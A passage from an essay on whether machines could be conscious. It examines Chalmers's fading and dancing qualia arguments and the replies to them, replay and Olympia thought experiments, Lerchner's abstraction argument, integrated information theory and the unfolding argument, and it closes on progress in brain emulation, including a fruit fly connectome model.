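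In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagined a patient whose experience shrinks as silicon chips replace parts of his brain. When the doctors hold up a red object, he wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice calmly say that he sees something red. Unlike Joe, who is mistaken about his experience, Searle's patient knows exactly what is happening to him, but his beliefs no longer control his behaviour.

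Chalmers asks where in the patient's head these new beliefs could be. The remaining neurons are doing what they would have done without the surgery, and Searle presumably doesn't think the chips are panicking. A paralysed person's brain is in a different state when he is silently terrified than when he is silently bored, but there is no such difference anywhere in Searle's patient, so his terror would have to be independent of everything happening in his head. If a silicon part instead caused paralysis or another loss of function, the patient would no longer be functionally equivalent to the original, and the principle would not apply to him.

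The reply works against the story as Searle tells it, but a critic may still object that the argument begs the question by holding Joe's judgements fixed. The argument can fairly hold his processing and behaviour fixed, because the principle is only about functionally equivalent systems. Holding his judgements fixed takes a further assumption, because if material might matter to experience, it might also matter to belief.

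Suppose it does. Then Joe gradually stops having beliefs as the chips replace his neurons, and his remarks about the uniforms are no longer mistakes because they no longer express judgements. A critic can consistently hold this, but it is hard to accept that Joe is losing all his beliefs while he follows the game, corrects his neighbour about the score and remembers where he parked. Chalmers thinks that if beliefs could change without any change in functioning, the link between thought and the brain would be arbitrary. Most critics therefore accept that Joe keeps his beliefs and ask whether it is so implausible that he is wrong.

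### Denial of blindness

Some people are badly wrong about their own experience. A person with Anton syndrome, which usually follows damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain, is blind but insists that he can see. He may describe a doctor's tie that isn't there and blame poor lighting when he walks into a chair. If he has no visual experience, as seems likely, he is as wrong about his sight as Joe is about the uniforms.

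Chalmers replies that these patients are not fully rational. Whatever forms their beliefs is damaged, and they invent explanations to cover the gaps, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. The cases certainly differ, because a doctor can detect Anton syndrome by holding up some fingers, and no such test would detect anything in Joe. The syndrome refutes the claim that nobody could be wrong about whether they are seeing, but step 6 is a weaker claim, limited to people whose faculties are intact.

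Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports Block's 2023 objection to the claim that Joe's faculties are intact. Joe's introspection is misfiring completely, which would naturally be called a pathology. He counts as healthy only if health depends on functional organisation alone, and that assumption is too close to the point in dispute. Mogensen thinks the objection exposes a real weakness in the Fading Qualia Argument, but he wouldn't be surprised if somebody found a way to repair it, since something very odd is going on in Joe.

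The evidence for step 6 also comes from comparisons of introspection with functioning, all of them in people whose brains are made of neurons. If experience depends on living tissue organised in the right way, these people will still rarely have faded experience while functioning normally, because they all have that tissue. Someone who thinks the material matters would therefore predict the same record of reliable introspection as Chalmers does, so that record is weak evidence about a brain that is half silicon.

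Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, argues that Chalmers's argument is meant to persuade people who are undecided about Robot. They must already doubt Robot's description of its own vivid experience, or they would not need the argument. Joe gives the same description, produced by the same pattern of processing, so it is unclear why they should trust it from Joe. They could extend their trust in ordinary people along the series towards Robot, or their doubts about Robot back towards ordinary people, and nothing in the set-up favours either.

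He also explains how Joe could make this mistake. Suppose, as a simplification, that introspection happens in one module, which queries the visual areas to detect an experience of red. The module is still made of neurons, but the visual areas are now silicon. They send back the same signal as before, so the module reaches the same conclusion whether or not the experience is there. Schwitzgebel compares this to a person with good eyesight looking at a red tree through a device that turns its red light green. Unsurprisingly, she will call the tree green.

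This seems to me the more damaging objection because Schwitzgebel does not need to find anyone who resembles Joe. We should expect Joe's error from the set-up itself.

It removes this support for the principle but doesn't show that the principle is false. He also defends a similar conclusion by arguing that humans would be suspiciously lucky if, of all the sophisticated species likely to exist in the universe, only those made of the right material had experience.

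### Stopping without fading

Other critics avoid Joe's mistakes by denying that anyone in the series has a dim experience. Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez proposed in 2024 that experience might stop abruptly without any jump in the laws. As Mogensen describes it, the vividness of experience, H, follows the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

where L tracks the number of active neurons. When L is −0.24, vividness can hold steady at about 0.77. When L is −0.26, the only steady value is 0, so vividness drains away. A tiny loss of neurons ends a vivid experience, although the equation is perfectly smooth. Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. H also passes through every value on its way down, and the equation alone doesn't tell us whether that takes a moment or an hour.

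Mogensen's own answer relies on vagueness. Suppose that an experience is a particular pattern of brain activity, much as water is H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that the pattern is one of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it with gold, bit by bit. At some stage there is no fact about whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether Joe has the original person's vivid experience, even though he definitely doesn't have a fainter one. In that case, nobody in the series definitely has a dim experience and misjudges it, and we couldn't truly say of any particular neuron that its loss ended the experience.

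The surgeons could make this harder by replacing all the visual neurons first. Joe would then presumably hear the crowd and see nothing, while insisting that he sees the game. To avoid this result, Mogensen needs holism, the view that sights and sounds are conscious only as parts of one overall experience, so they cannot disappear separately. Chalmers accepts a version of holism, but he doubts that experience can have borderline cases. Mogensen answers that what counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so anyone who thinks experience is brain activity already has reason to expect borderline cases.

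For readers who still want a sharp boundary, he offers another comparison. Someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter until there is no sentence left, but the socks it describes do not get paler along the way. An experience might likewise keep its full content until whatever carries that content fails.

These replies show that someone who thinks experience depends on living tissue can reject the conclusion without accepting that Joe is massively mistaken. They are not evidence that experience depends on it.

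### Dancing qualia

The fading qualia argument does not rule out inverted qualia. If the silicon system sees blue where the original brain sees red, the intermediate systems might see shades of purple, and they would still be right about how vivid their experiences were and which colours differed. Chalmers therefore gives a second argument against inversion.

If replacing a brain's neurons a tenth at a time eventually turned an experience of red into one of blue, at least one of the ten stages would make a noticeable difference. If every stage changed the experience by less than the smallest difference a person could notice, the total change would be less than ten such differences, and red and blue are further apart than that.

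For simplicity, suppose that it is the first. The surgeons build a silicon copy of that tenth of the brain and install it beside the original, with a switch. Both circuits receive the same inputs, but only one at a time sends signals to the rest of the brain. The person looks at a red apple and someone flips the switch. By hypothesis, the apple now looks blue to him. But the rest of his brain receives exactly the signals it would have received anyway, so he does not flinch, hesitate or remark on the change. If someone kept flipping the switch, the apple would alternate between looking red and looking blue to him without his noticing.

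Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than the case of Joe. He again assumes that systems with the same organisation have the same beliefs, so flipping the switch adds no new judgement. He now assumes that a rational person who is paying attention can notice a large, sudden change in experience. He also assumes that, under the laws of nature, an idle circuit has no influence on experience. Schwitzgebel has a small doubt about this last assumption, because a brain with a spare circuit and a switch is not organised exactly like a brain without them, but he does not pursue it.

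Schwitzgebel's main objection is one he had already made in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (2010). He argued that it would not be absurd for introspection to miss the change if the front of the brain receives exactly the same input. If the switch instead replaced the introspection module itself, the person would have no concept or memory suited to tracking the difference, much as someone may not notice after a blink that a shade of maroon looks slightly different. Red and blue differ far more than two maroons, but the set-up guarantees that nothing in the person's processing registers the change.

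Chalmers warns that if such changes can happen, they may be happening to everyone all the time. The molecules in a neuron constantly change while it keeps doing the same job, and he sees no principled way to separate changes that matter from changes that don't, except by whether they alter the neuron's function. This argument is too quick, because someone who thinks experience requires living tissue can draw the line there, and replacing one molecule with another in a living cell doesn't cross it.

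He also predicts that a person who actually tried the switch would report a constant red, and that the evidence would be hard to dispute. But the person would give that report whether or not the colour changed, so it is not evidence for either possibility. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, makes the same point about neural replacement in general.

Chalmers points out some gaps in the argument. It does not rule out a very mild inversion, such as one between two similar shades of red, or one confined to the unattended edges of vision. The switched portion also can't be too large, because replacing half a brain might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare. A circuit that runs much faster or slower than the brain could not replace part of it, although one could try the switch on a slowed-down or sped-up version of the system. And no switch can change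 a person's past, so the argument does not rule out the idea that experience depends directly on history. He thinks it would be arbitrary for the laws of nature to let experience differ only in such cases. In 1995 he considered dancing qualia the stronger of the two arguments, but according to Mogensen he now considers fading qualia stronger.

### From chips to a program

Neither argument shows that anyone could make the chips, or that non-living parts can do everything neurons do. Chalmers says that if silicon cannot do what a neuron does, silicon systems are irrelevant to his principle. The principle supports premise 2, that causal dynamics at the right grain fix experience. Because it is conditional, it could be true even if no machine ever satisfied premise 1.

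The series is a way of comparing two systems, so no one has to perform the surgery. The argument also covers a machine built from scratch, as long as a series of functionally equivalent systems could connect it with the brain. For special hardware with a chip for each neuron, the series already described does this.

Extending the argument to software takes a longer series of replacements. Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, which produces something like the nation of China, and then having fewer and fewer people do the same jobs. Each person keeps a written record of the state of every component he is responsible for. Eventually one person does all the work, much as in Searle's Chinese room. Chalmers argues that if the marks on paper still have the brain's causal organisation, the system has experience, though the person handling the paper does not share it. One could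 merge chips in the same way, until a single processor updated the records of every neuron in turn.

The conclusion depends on that "if". Before two chips merge, a signal from one acts directly on the other, but afterwards a processor reads one stored number and writes another. The outputs are the same, but critics can deny that one neuron's record acts on the next neuron's record as the neurons themselves did, and integrated information theory implies that the conclusion is false for conventional digital computers.

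The argument still applies after the merger only if the replacement does more than match the brain's outputs. Suppose the surgeons replaced larger and larger blocks of the brain with lookup tables, which list the right output for every possible history of inputs, until one unimaginably large table replaced the whole brain. The person's reports would never change, but Chalmers could deny that the table has experience, because these steps destroy the organisation that he takes belief to depend on. His argument applies to a program that models the whole brain at once only if, while the program runs, its parts affect one another in the pattern that the neurons did.

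## Whether a computer running the emulation has the brain's causes

Merging the chips into one processor doesn't change the machine's outputs, but it does change how each state brings about the next. A row of floats in a dry pool illustrates the difference. Each float sits on a motorised rod, and a computer moves it up and down to match a recording of the sea's swell at one spot. A crest seems to run along the row at the right speed. In the sea, moving water pushes the water next to it, so a breakwater changes the waves behind it. But if someone grabs one float, the others keep rising and falling on schedule, because their motion doesn't depend on their neighbours.

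The floats go through the same sequence of states as the swell, but not from the same causes. A software emulation differs from the floats in one important way, because it computes each state afresh and responds to new input. But one processor sets every stored value, much as one controller moves every float. Premise 1 is true of software only if the stored values still cause one another as the brain's states do.

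### Replaying a brain

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, imagine doing to a brain what the controller does to the floats. A volunteer sees a green light and presses a button to report it. Meanwhile, equipment records every action potential, the brief electrical pulse a neuron uses to signal, in every neuron in her brain. Nobody can do this yet. The largest electrode array they mention has 65,536 channels, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. But playing the recording back into her neurons would extend a real technique, the voltage clamp, in which an amplifier injects whatever current will hold a cell at a chosen voltage. Experimenters have recorded a pulse at a squid's giant synapse, replayed it into the same cell and seen almost the same response in the next cell.

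The thought experiment then goes through three steps.

1. Clamps force every neuron to repeat its recording and override all other influences on it. In the original scene, neuron a fired and made neuron b fire. Now both fire at the same moments as before, but the controller causes both pulses. The neurons that move her finger fire too, so she presses the button.
2. Light-sensitive receptors let the experimenters block every synapse in the brain. The neurons can no longer affect one another, but the clamps keep them firing on schedule. The connections to the spinal cord stay open, and she presses the button again.
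3. Surgeons cut out the visual cortex and carry it away, still alive and still clamped. They can go on cutting until every neuron lies by itself, firing at its appointed times.

Gidon and colleagues ask at which step, if any, she stops seeing green. The firing is the same throughout, so anyone who thinks that firing alone produces experience should accept that scattered neurons can experience green. They argue that several theories in neuroscience give no reason to say she stops seeing green at an earlier step, including recurrent processing theory, which ties experience to feedback between areas of the cortex. If feedback matters only because of the firing it causes, the clamps supply that firing just as well. Theorists who tie experience to the brain's electromagnetic field can say she stops seeing green at step 3, when surgery changes the field. Searle's answer depends on which biological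 powers produce experience. If that power is the spread of a pulse along a nerve fibre, it survives the replay.

They also think that functionalist theories can be compatible with experience during the replay, and give the example of global workspace theory, which ties experience to the broadcasting of information across the brain. This seems to credit the replay with too much, because the clamped brain does not have the causal dynamics of the original. If someone swapped the green light for a red one, it would carry on exactly as before. A functionalist can therefore say that experience stops at step 1. The replay differs in this way from neuron replacement, which changed the brain's material but kept its causes.

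Gidon and colleagues raise a puzzle about this answer. If clamps replayed the activity of every muscle cell in a heart, the heart would still pump blood, so why should a brain be different? One reply is that pumping is an effect on something else, the blood, and such an effect needs only the right movements at the right times. The floats would also lift a swimmer who lay across them. But experience may not be an effect on something else.

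Even with perfect equipment, the replay they call decisive would not show whether experience depends on firing or on causes, because the clamps make the volunteer press the button whatever she experiences. Her remembering the light afterwards would not help either, since the same firing would have stored the same memory whether or not she experienced the light. They also suggest that visual implants might provide clues. If causes between neurons matter, driving more and more of the visual cortex with electrodes should at some point dim the patient's sight. But if the driven cortex still sends its usual signals onward, the patient will describe normal sight whether or not it has dimmed, as Joe does in the fading qualia argument.

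### Parts that never act

In the replay, neuron a no longer makes b fire, and b would no longer respond if a did something different. A standby clamp removes only the second. Suppose each neuron has a clamp that compares it with the recording and intervenes only if the neuron departs from it. The volunteer sees the same green light from the same starting state, no neuron departs from the recording, and each one fires because other neurons made it fire. If the light had been red, though, the clamps would have imposed the pattern for green. The brain and clamps together therefore lack the brain's causal dynamics, but it is hard to believe that she loses her experience because of equipment that never intervenes.

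In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin described a similar problem for the view that experience consists in running a program. He imagined a computer made of water troughs and hoses, running a program that supposedly produces an experience when given a certain input. He then described a second machine, Olympia, whose troughs are arranged so that an arm moving steadily along them fills and empties them in the same sequence as in that run. Olympia would go through this sequence whatever the input, so it does not run the program.

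We can now attach a copy of the original computer to each trough, with a mechanism that hands control to the copy if the trough is not in the expected state. The enlarged machine responds correctly to every input, so it runs the program. But none of the copies does anything on the original input.

Maudlin assumed that two systems with the same physical activity over some period have the same experience during it. Olympia has the same activity with and without the idle copies. If running the program is enough for experience, Olympia has experience with the copies, and so also without them, although without them it can only repeat one sequence. A computational functionalist has to reject this conclusion or the assumption that leads to it.

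In Kanai and Ma's version of functionalism (*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, 2026), a capacity to respond differently counts only if it belongs to a part that helps produce the present state. This rule excludes the copies, so Olympia lacks the experience with or without them. An ordinary computer can still qualify, because the memory it would use in a different situation is the same memory it is already reading and writing.

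This fits the extreme cases, but the boundary is hard to draw. Many neurons stay silent during any given experience. Kanai and Ma could say that a silent neuron takes part because its silence affects the cells it connects to, but one might say the same of a copy that doesn't intervene. One could also reject Maudlin's assumption. A fuse protects a house even if it never blows, so idle parts can affect a system's properties, though it is less clear whether experience can depend on them. Either way, Olympia is not a good model of an emulation, because an emulation's stored values affect what happens at every step.

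### Rocks and walls

It also has to be a fact that the machine is running the emulation and not some other program. Putnam's argument about ordinary objects and Searle's about his wall seem to show that there is no such fact. For example, after one pulse the three-unit network described earlier goes from all off to A on, then to B on, then back to all off. A rock warming in the sun is in exact physical states r1, r2, r3 and r4 at four successive moments, all different because the changing conditions around the rock never leave it in quite the same state twice. We can define "all off" as r1 or r4, "A on" as r2, and "B on" as r3. Under this scheme the rock goes through the network's run, and the laws of physics take it from each state to the next. With enough moments, the rock goes through a run of a brain emulation in the same way.

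The scheme covers only what happened and assigns nothing to the rock for the case in which a second pulse arrives, so it fails the requirement that the two systems also match in situations that never arise. In 1996 Chalmers conceded that this requirement is not enough on its own. Suppose the rock contains a clock that always ticks and a dial that somebody could have set differently. Each dial setting can stand for a different starting state of some machine without inputs, and the ticks can stand for the run that follows. The rock would then have gone through a different run if it had started differently, so by this requirement alone, a clock and a dial would run every program that takes no input.

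He therefore requires states to have parts. A, B and C must correspond to three separate places in the rock, and changing the place for A must change what happens next at the place for B. If someone warms one patch of a rock, no other patch switches on and off according to the table. Kanai and Ma add that the groupings of physical states must belong to the system itself, meaning that each affects how the system responds when disturbed. A code that an observer invents afterward does not meet this condition. Rocks and walls fail these requirements, but that does not show that a computer meets them.

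### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that no refinement of this kind can remove the need for an interpreter. A transistor settles near 5 volts or near 0 without anyone's help, but someone has to treat everything near 5 volts as the symbol 1. Lerchner calls this step alphabetization, and he argues that only a conscious being with concepts of its own, which he calls the mapmaker, can perform it. He concludes that computation presupposes consciousness and cannot produce it, and he compares expecting it to do so with expecting the formula for gravity to weigh something.

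His main example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key used to interpret them, the voltages represent a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of share prices. Nothing about the voltages makes one key more correct than the others.

Functionalists can agree about the keys, and can agree that the same numbers describe a buoy or a pendulum, because they don't think experience depends on what a machine's states stand for. But the mapmaker can't freely choose which voltages to group together. In the three-unit network, whether "on" and "off" followed a reliable rule depended on how much voltage carried over between ticks, not on anyone's interpretation.

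Lerchner also says that different groupings of the same voltages give different computations, and a small example shows that he is right about this. Suppose a gate has three voltage levels, and its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If we count only the high level as 1, the output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If we count the middle level as 1 too, the output is 1 exactly when at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR.

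The gate has both structures whether or not a user chooses between them. The example therefore shows that one device can run several computations at once, not that computation depends on an observer. But it leaves functionalists with the odd possibility that one machine might have several experiences at different grains. Kanai and Ma accept that possibility.

Lerchner's conclusion has had a mixed reception. *Computation Enables Action*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that there is nothing magical about biological brains. This objection does not count against his argument, because he allows that an artificial system with the right physical make-up could be conscious. He denies only that its program could make it conscious.

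A more serious objection to Lerchner comes from philosophers such as Gualtiero Piccinini, who define computation by what the parts of a mechanism do, without mentioning meaning. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) defend Lerchner in *From Maps to Metabolism*. They argue that if a brain and a chip carry out the same computation, the computation must be an abstract type to which both belong, and somebody has to decide which systems belong to it. The computation is an abstract type, but it doesn't follow that somebody has to decide what belongs to it. An ocean swell and the waves on a pond share a dispersion relation, which is as abstract as any computation, and that relation held for ponds long before anyone wrote it down.

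Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because its voltage crosses a threshold, never because something hurts. The same is true of a neuron when it fires. He would answer that pain in a living brain is physical, so it can have physical effects. A functionalist can agree and add that pain is the brain's physical organisation, which a machine might share.

He puts so much weight on labels that he says even an analogue chip is cut off from experience as soon as someone identifies one of its states as a "readout". But identifying a state changes nothing inside the chip, so a chip with the physical dynamics that he thinks experience requires would still have them after an engineer named one of its voltages. His argument is convincing against the idea that the meaning of a program's symbols could produce experience, but it does not rule out that a running machine's organisation could.

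### Inside the processor

A running emulation passes the test that the rock fails. Suppose memory location 7 holds the voltage of neuron 7, which excites neuron 12. If a technician overwrites the number in location 7 between updates, the number in location 12 will change at the next update, just as neuron 12's voltage would change if neuron 7's were altered. She can repeat this for every connection in the brain. The result does not depend on how anyone interprets the numbers.

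However, the match holds only at certain moments. A typical program computes all the new values from a stored copy of the old ones, so overwriting an old value after the processor has used it has no effect. Neurons have no such schedule. Location 7 also influences location 12 through a processor that handles all the other pairs of neurons in turn. With a different program in memory, location 7 would not influence location 12.

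Neurons also affect one another through intermediate steps, such as the release of a chemical and the opening of a channel, so indirectness alone can't be the problem. Chalmers counts the program as having the brain's organisation because each state depends on the others in the right way, by whatever route. He seems to be right at the grain of neurons' states, and an accurate enough program satisfies premise 1. A critic then has to deny premise 2 at that grain by arguing that experience depends on how the machine's physical parts act on one another, and not only on how its stored states depend on one another.

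### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory is the most detailed attempt to make that case. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) start from experience, whereas most theories start from the brain and ask how it could produce experience. They list five properties that they think every experience has, and from each they infer a requirement that a physical system must meet to account for experience.

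| Every experience | So its physical basis must |
|---|---|
| Exists for its own subject | Have parts that affect one another, and not just affect things outside |
| Is this particular experience | Be in a state that picks out a particular cause and effect |
| Is a single whole | Lose some of its cause-and-effect power however one divides it |
| Has definite borders | Consist of one particular set of parts at one particular grain |
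| Has a structure | Have a matching structure of causes and effects among its parts |

To test for the third requirement, a theorist tabulates how likely each state of the system is to follow each other state. She then cuts one part's influence on another by replacing it with random noise, and measures how much less definite the system's own causes and effects become. The cut that makes the least difference gives the system's integrated information, written φ. If some cut makes no difference, φ is zero and the system is not a single whole.

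A circuit that Kanai and Ma use for a different purpose makes a good example. It has two units, which we can call P and Q. At each tick P takes Q's old value, and Q takes P's old value, reversed if an outside line is on. While the line is off, the two units simply swap values, so if P is on and Q is off, the next state is certain to be P off and Q on. Now let a coin toss replace Q's influence on P. The probability of the correct next state falls from 1 to ½, and in a simplified version of the measure the loss is

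log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit.

Cutting P's influence on Q makes the same difference, so the pair is a whole. If Q affected P but P did not affect Q, cutting the link from P to Q would make no difference, and φ would be zero. According to this theory, a network in which all influence runs one way has no experience as a whole, however sophisticated its output.

The result for computers depends largely on the fourth requirement, exclusion. Many overlapping sets of parts may have some integrated information, and so may coarser and finer descriptions of the same parts. Under exclusion, only the one with the most integrated information has experience. A crowd therefore has no experience of its own, even though its members influence one another, because each member's brain is far more integrated than the crowd.

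Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, offer evidence from brain damage. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose nearly all of it do not complain of reduced consciousness. The theory can account for this, because the cerebellum consists largely of small modules that work independently, while the cortex is densely interconnected. The evidence counts against the idea that experience depends simply on the number of neurons, but not against functionalism, since the cerebellum and the cortex also do different jobs.

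### Four gates and 117

In a conventional computer, each transistor acts directly on only a few others, and data passes between processor and memory through shared channels. Dividing the machine in two therefore changes its causal structure little, whereas dividing some of the small loops of circuitry inside it changes theirs much more. By exclusion, those loops count as entities, rather than the machine as a whole. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a statement of the theorists' position, says that the computer would probably break down into many parts with no significant causal structure, whatever software it ran. Tononi and Koch conclude that a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience next to nothing.

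In 2024, Graham Findlay and colleagues analysed a system of four logic gates that affect one another densely enough to form one integrated whole. They then designed a simple computer of 117 gates, with a program in its memory, that reproduces the behaviour of the four. Kanai and Ma describe the two systems as fully equivalent in function. But when Findlay and colleagues applied the theory to the computer's gates, they found that the gates formed much smaller wholes rather than a single one. So on this theory, the two systems do not have the same experience, even though they behave the same way.

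According to the theory in *What we are is more than what we do*, an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. An emulation with a circuit for each neuron and a wire for each connection might have such a structure. A program with identical outputs would not have it, because its "neurons" are numbers that the same processor updates in turn.

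Kanai and Ma question whether a computer's gates are the right units to analyse. A unit could instead be a combination of physical elements, such as a weighted sum of several voltages, and some combinations may capture the machine's own organisation better than gates do. Tononi and colleagues allow larger units, but only if those units are themselves maximally integrated. A simulated neuron spread across memory and processor would probably fail this test. Anyone who rejects their conclusion about computers therefore has to reject their rule for choosing units.

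One could reject it, because Tononi and colleagues regard the five properties of experience as beyond doubt but describe the move from experience to the physical world as an inference to a good explanation, which is less secure. Someone can agree that her own experience has definite borders and still doubt that only one grain of a physical system can have experience. Kanai and Ma doubt this claim about grain. If a coarse organisation can support an experience regardless of what happens at finer grains, a program's simulated neurons may be enough to support one.

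### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that no experiment could support a theory of this kind. Their argument relies on a way of removing loops from a network. For example, the circuit of P and Q can be replaced with a row of pairs of units, one pair for each tick, in which each pair feeds the next. For as many ticks as there are pairs, the row gives the same outputs as the original circuit for any input. But influence runs only forward along the row, so its integrated information is zero.

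One could in principle unfold a brain in the same way for a limited period of its activity, though the resulting network would be enormous. It would say everything the person says in that period, including that it sees green. Researchers test theories of consciousness against what people report. If they believe the unfolded network's reports, integrated information theory is false, and if they don't, no report could confirm what the theory claims about the network. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories based on causal structure are either false or outside science.

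Removing a circuit's feedback loops doesn't always take extra parts. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes two circuits that could operate the same electronic tollbooth. Both go through the same eight functional states with the same inputs and outputs, and they differ only in the binary codes that represent those states. The circuit with randomly assigned codes has feedback and positive integrated information, while in the one with carefully chosen codes, information flows in only one direction between components and integrated information is zero.

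The same can be done with the circuit of P and Q. A second circuit can be built from two units, R and S, where R stands for "P and Q differ" and S stands for "P is on". R reverses whenever the outside line is on and otherwise stays as it is. S reverses whenever R was on. If everything starts off and the line comes on for one tick, P and S both go off, on, off, on from the next tick. The two circuits always give the same outputs for the same inputs. But S never affects R, so only P and Q form a whole of two units.

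The theorists reply that behaviour is only evidence of experience, and that the unfolding argument wrongly treats it as the measure. They regard consciousness as a matter of being, not doing, and think that experience and behaviour can each occur without the other. Tononi and Koch give the examples of a sleepwalker, who may talk without experiencing anything, and a dreamer, who lies still and silent during a vivid experience. They propose to test the theory first in people whose reports we have good reason to trust, for instance by comparing waking with deep sleep, and only then to apply it to brain-damaged patients, animals and machines.

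This is a good answer to the charge that the theory is untestable. If losing the cerebellum abolished consciousness, that would count against the theory. But all these tests involve living brains, and nobody can unfold a brain or run it on a processor while keeping its behaviour the same. A rival theory could make the same predictions as integrated information theory about every brain ever studied and still imply that software can have experiences. Successful tests in people would therefore only indirectly support the theory's conclusion about computers.

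Functionalists have the same difficulty. No report from the giant lookup table described earlier could show whether Chalmers would be right to deny it experience. Kanai and Ma distinguish the loop from its unfolded copy because a single operation holds Q fixed in the loop, whereas the copy requires holding a different unit fixed at every tick. They think this protects their theory from the unfolding argument. It shows that the two machines differ inside, but not that the difference matters to experience. Only someone who thinks behaviour is enough to establish whether a machine has experience avoids the difficulty.

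### Software and special hardware

A program can therefore have the brain's causal dynamics at the level of neurons' states, but not at the level of physical parts acting on one another. Special hardware might have them at both levels, so the main views disagree more about software than about hardware.

| View | Emulation in software | Hardware with a circuit for each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Has the brain's experience if its states depend on one another as the brain's do | The same |
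| Kanai and Ma | Undecided: the running machine's own states must have the relevant organisation | The same test applies |
| Searle | No experience from the program alone | Possible, if the hardware has the brain's causal powers |
| Lerchner | No experience | Possible, but only because of its physical make-up |
| Integrated information theory | Next to no experience | Much the same experience as the brain, if its causal structure is close enough |

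Under integrated information theory, special hardware would not be enough to guarantee a single experience like the woman's. Some brain-inspired chips save space by using one physical circuit to do the work of many neurons in turn, much as an ordinary processor does on a larger scale. Even if each neuron had its own circuit, the circuits might be more integrated internally than the network that joins them. Under the theory's exclusion postulate, the machine would then contain billions of tiny wholes and no single experience like hers. To satisfy the theory, engineers would have to copy the brain's pattern of physical influence at the right grain and make sure that no smaller part of the machine was more integrated than the whole.

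## What a copy might leave out of living tissue

A machine with a circuit for every neuron and a wire for every connection would still leave out most of what a brain contains. Gases and hormones drift between neurons, supporting cells called glia surround them, weak electric fields pass through them, and each cell constantly feeds and repairs itself. Premise 1 requires the machine to include any of these that affect the brain's dynamics at the chosen grain. Models of small brains give some evidence about how much a copy can omit.

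### What researchers have copied

To copy a brain, researchers need to record its activity, map its structure and build a running model. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews progress on all three. By the report's definition, a language model trained on a woman's diary is not an emulation, because it lacks the processes that led her to write it. The model may write in her style, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably make up the details. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

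A connectome is a structural map of a brain. To make one, technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system, in about ten datasets | About half |
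| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | About 80 per cent, too slowly to catch single spikes |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | Most of the brain's volume, but not cell by cell |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent of the brain | About a million |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Very small samples, in patients |

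In the human sample, researchers have fully checked only 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent zebrafish connectomes. Even at $100 each, the neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to reconstruct, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Researchers have simulated networks close to the human brain in size, but these use simplified neurons and don't reproduce any actual person's wiring, which nobody has mapped.

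Researchers can image a brain's structure years after death, but they can record its activity only while it is alive. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect maps of structure to stay well ahead of recordings of activity. Researchers very rarely have both from the same animal. The fruit fly is the best test so far of how much a model can predict from wiring alone.

### A fly's wiring as a program

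Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the connectome of an adult fly into a network of 127,400 model neurons. Each neuron has a voltage v, in millivolts, and an input s that is still taking effect. With time in milliseconds, the two change as follows:

dv/dt = (s − (v + 52)) / 20

ds/dt = −s / 5

Without signals from other neurons, a simulated neuron's input decays to zero and its voltage settles at −52 millivolts. When another neuron fires, the input changes after 1.8 milliseconds. It rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two, or falls by that amount if the other neuron is inhibitory. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. Its voltage then returns to −52 millivolts, and it cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

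Suppose a neuron at rest receives one spike through 50 excitatory synapses. Its input jumps by 13.75, and its voltage peaks about 9 milliseconds later at 2.2 millivolts above rest. To fire, it must reach 7 millivolts above rest. Three such spikes arriving together would raise its voltage by 6.5 millivolts, which is not enough, but four would raise it by 8.7 millivolts and make it fire.

The modellers took the wiring from the connectome and used software that predicts each neuron's neurotransmitter to determine whether it excites or inhibits. They took the other constants from earlier studies of flies, except for the 0.275, which they adjusted to fit what was known about feeding. They did not train the network to do anything.

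When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only one of 100 runs. The model also predicted that a class of taste neurons would inhibit feeding, which was surprising because earlier work had linked these neurons to an attraction to low levels of salt. When the experimenters switched them on with light in real flies, the flies extended their feeding tubes to weak sugar less often.

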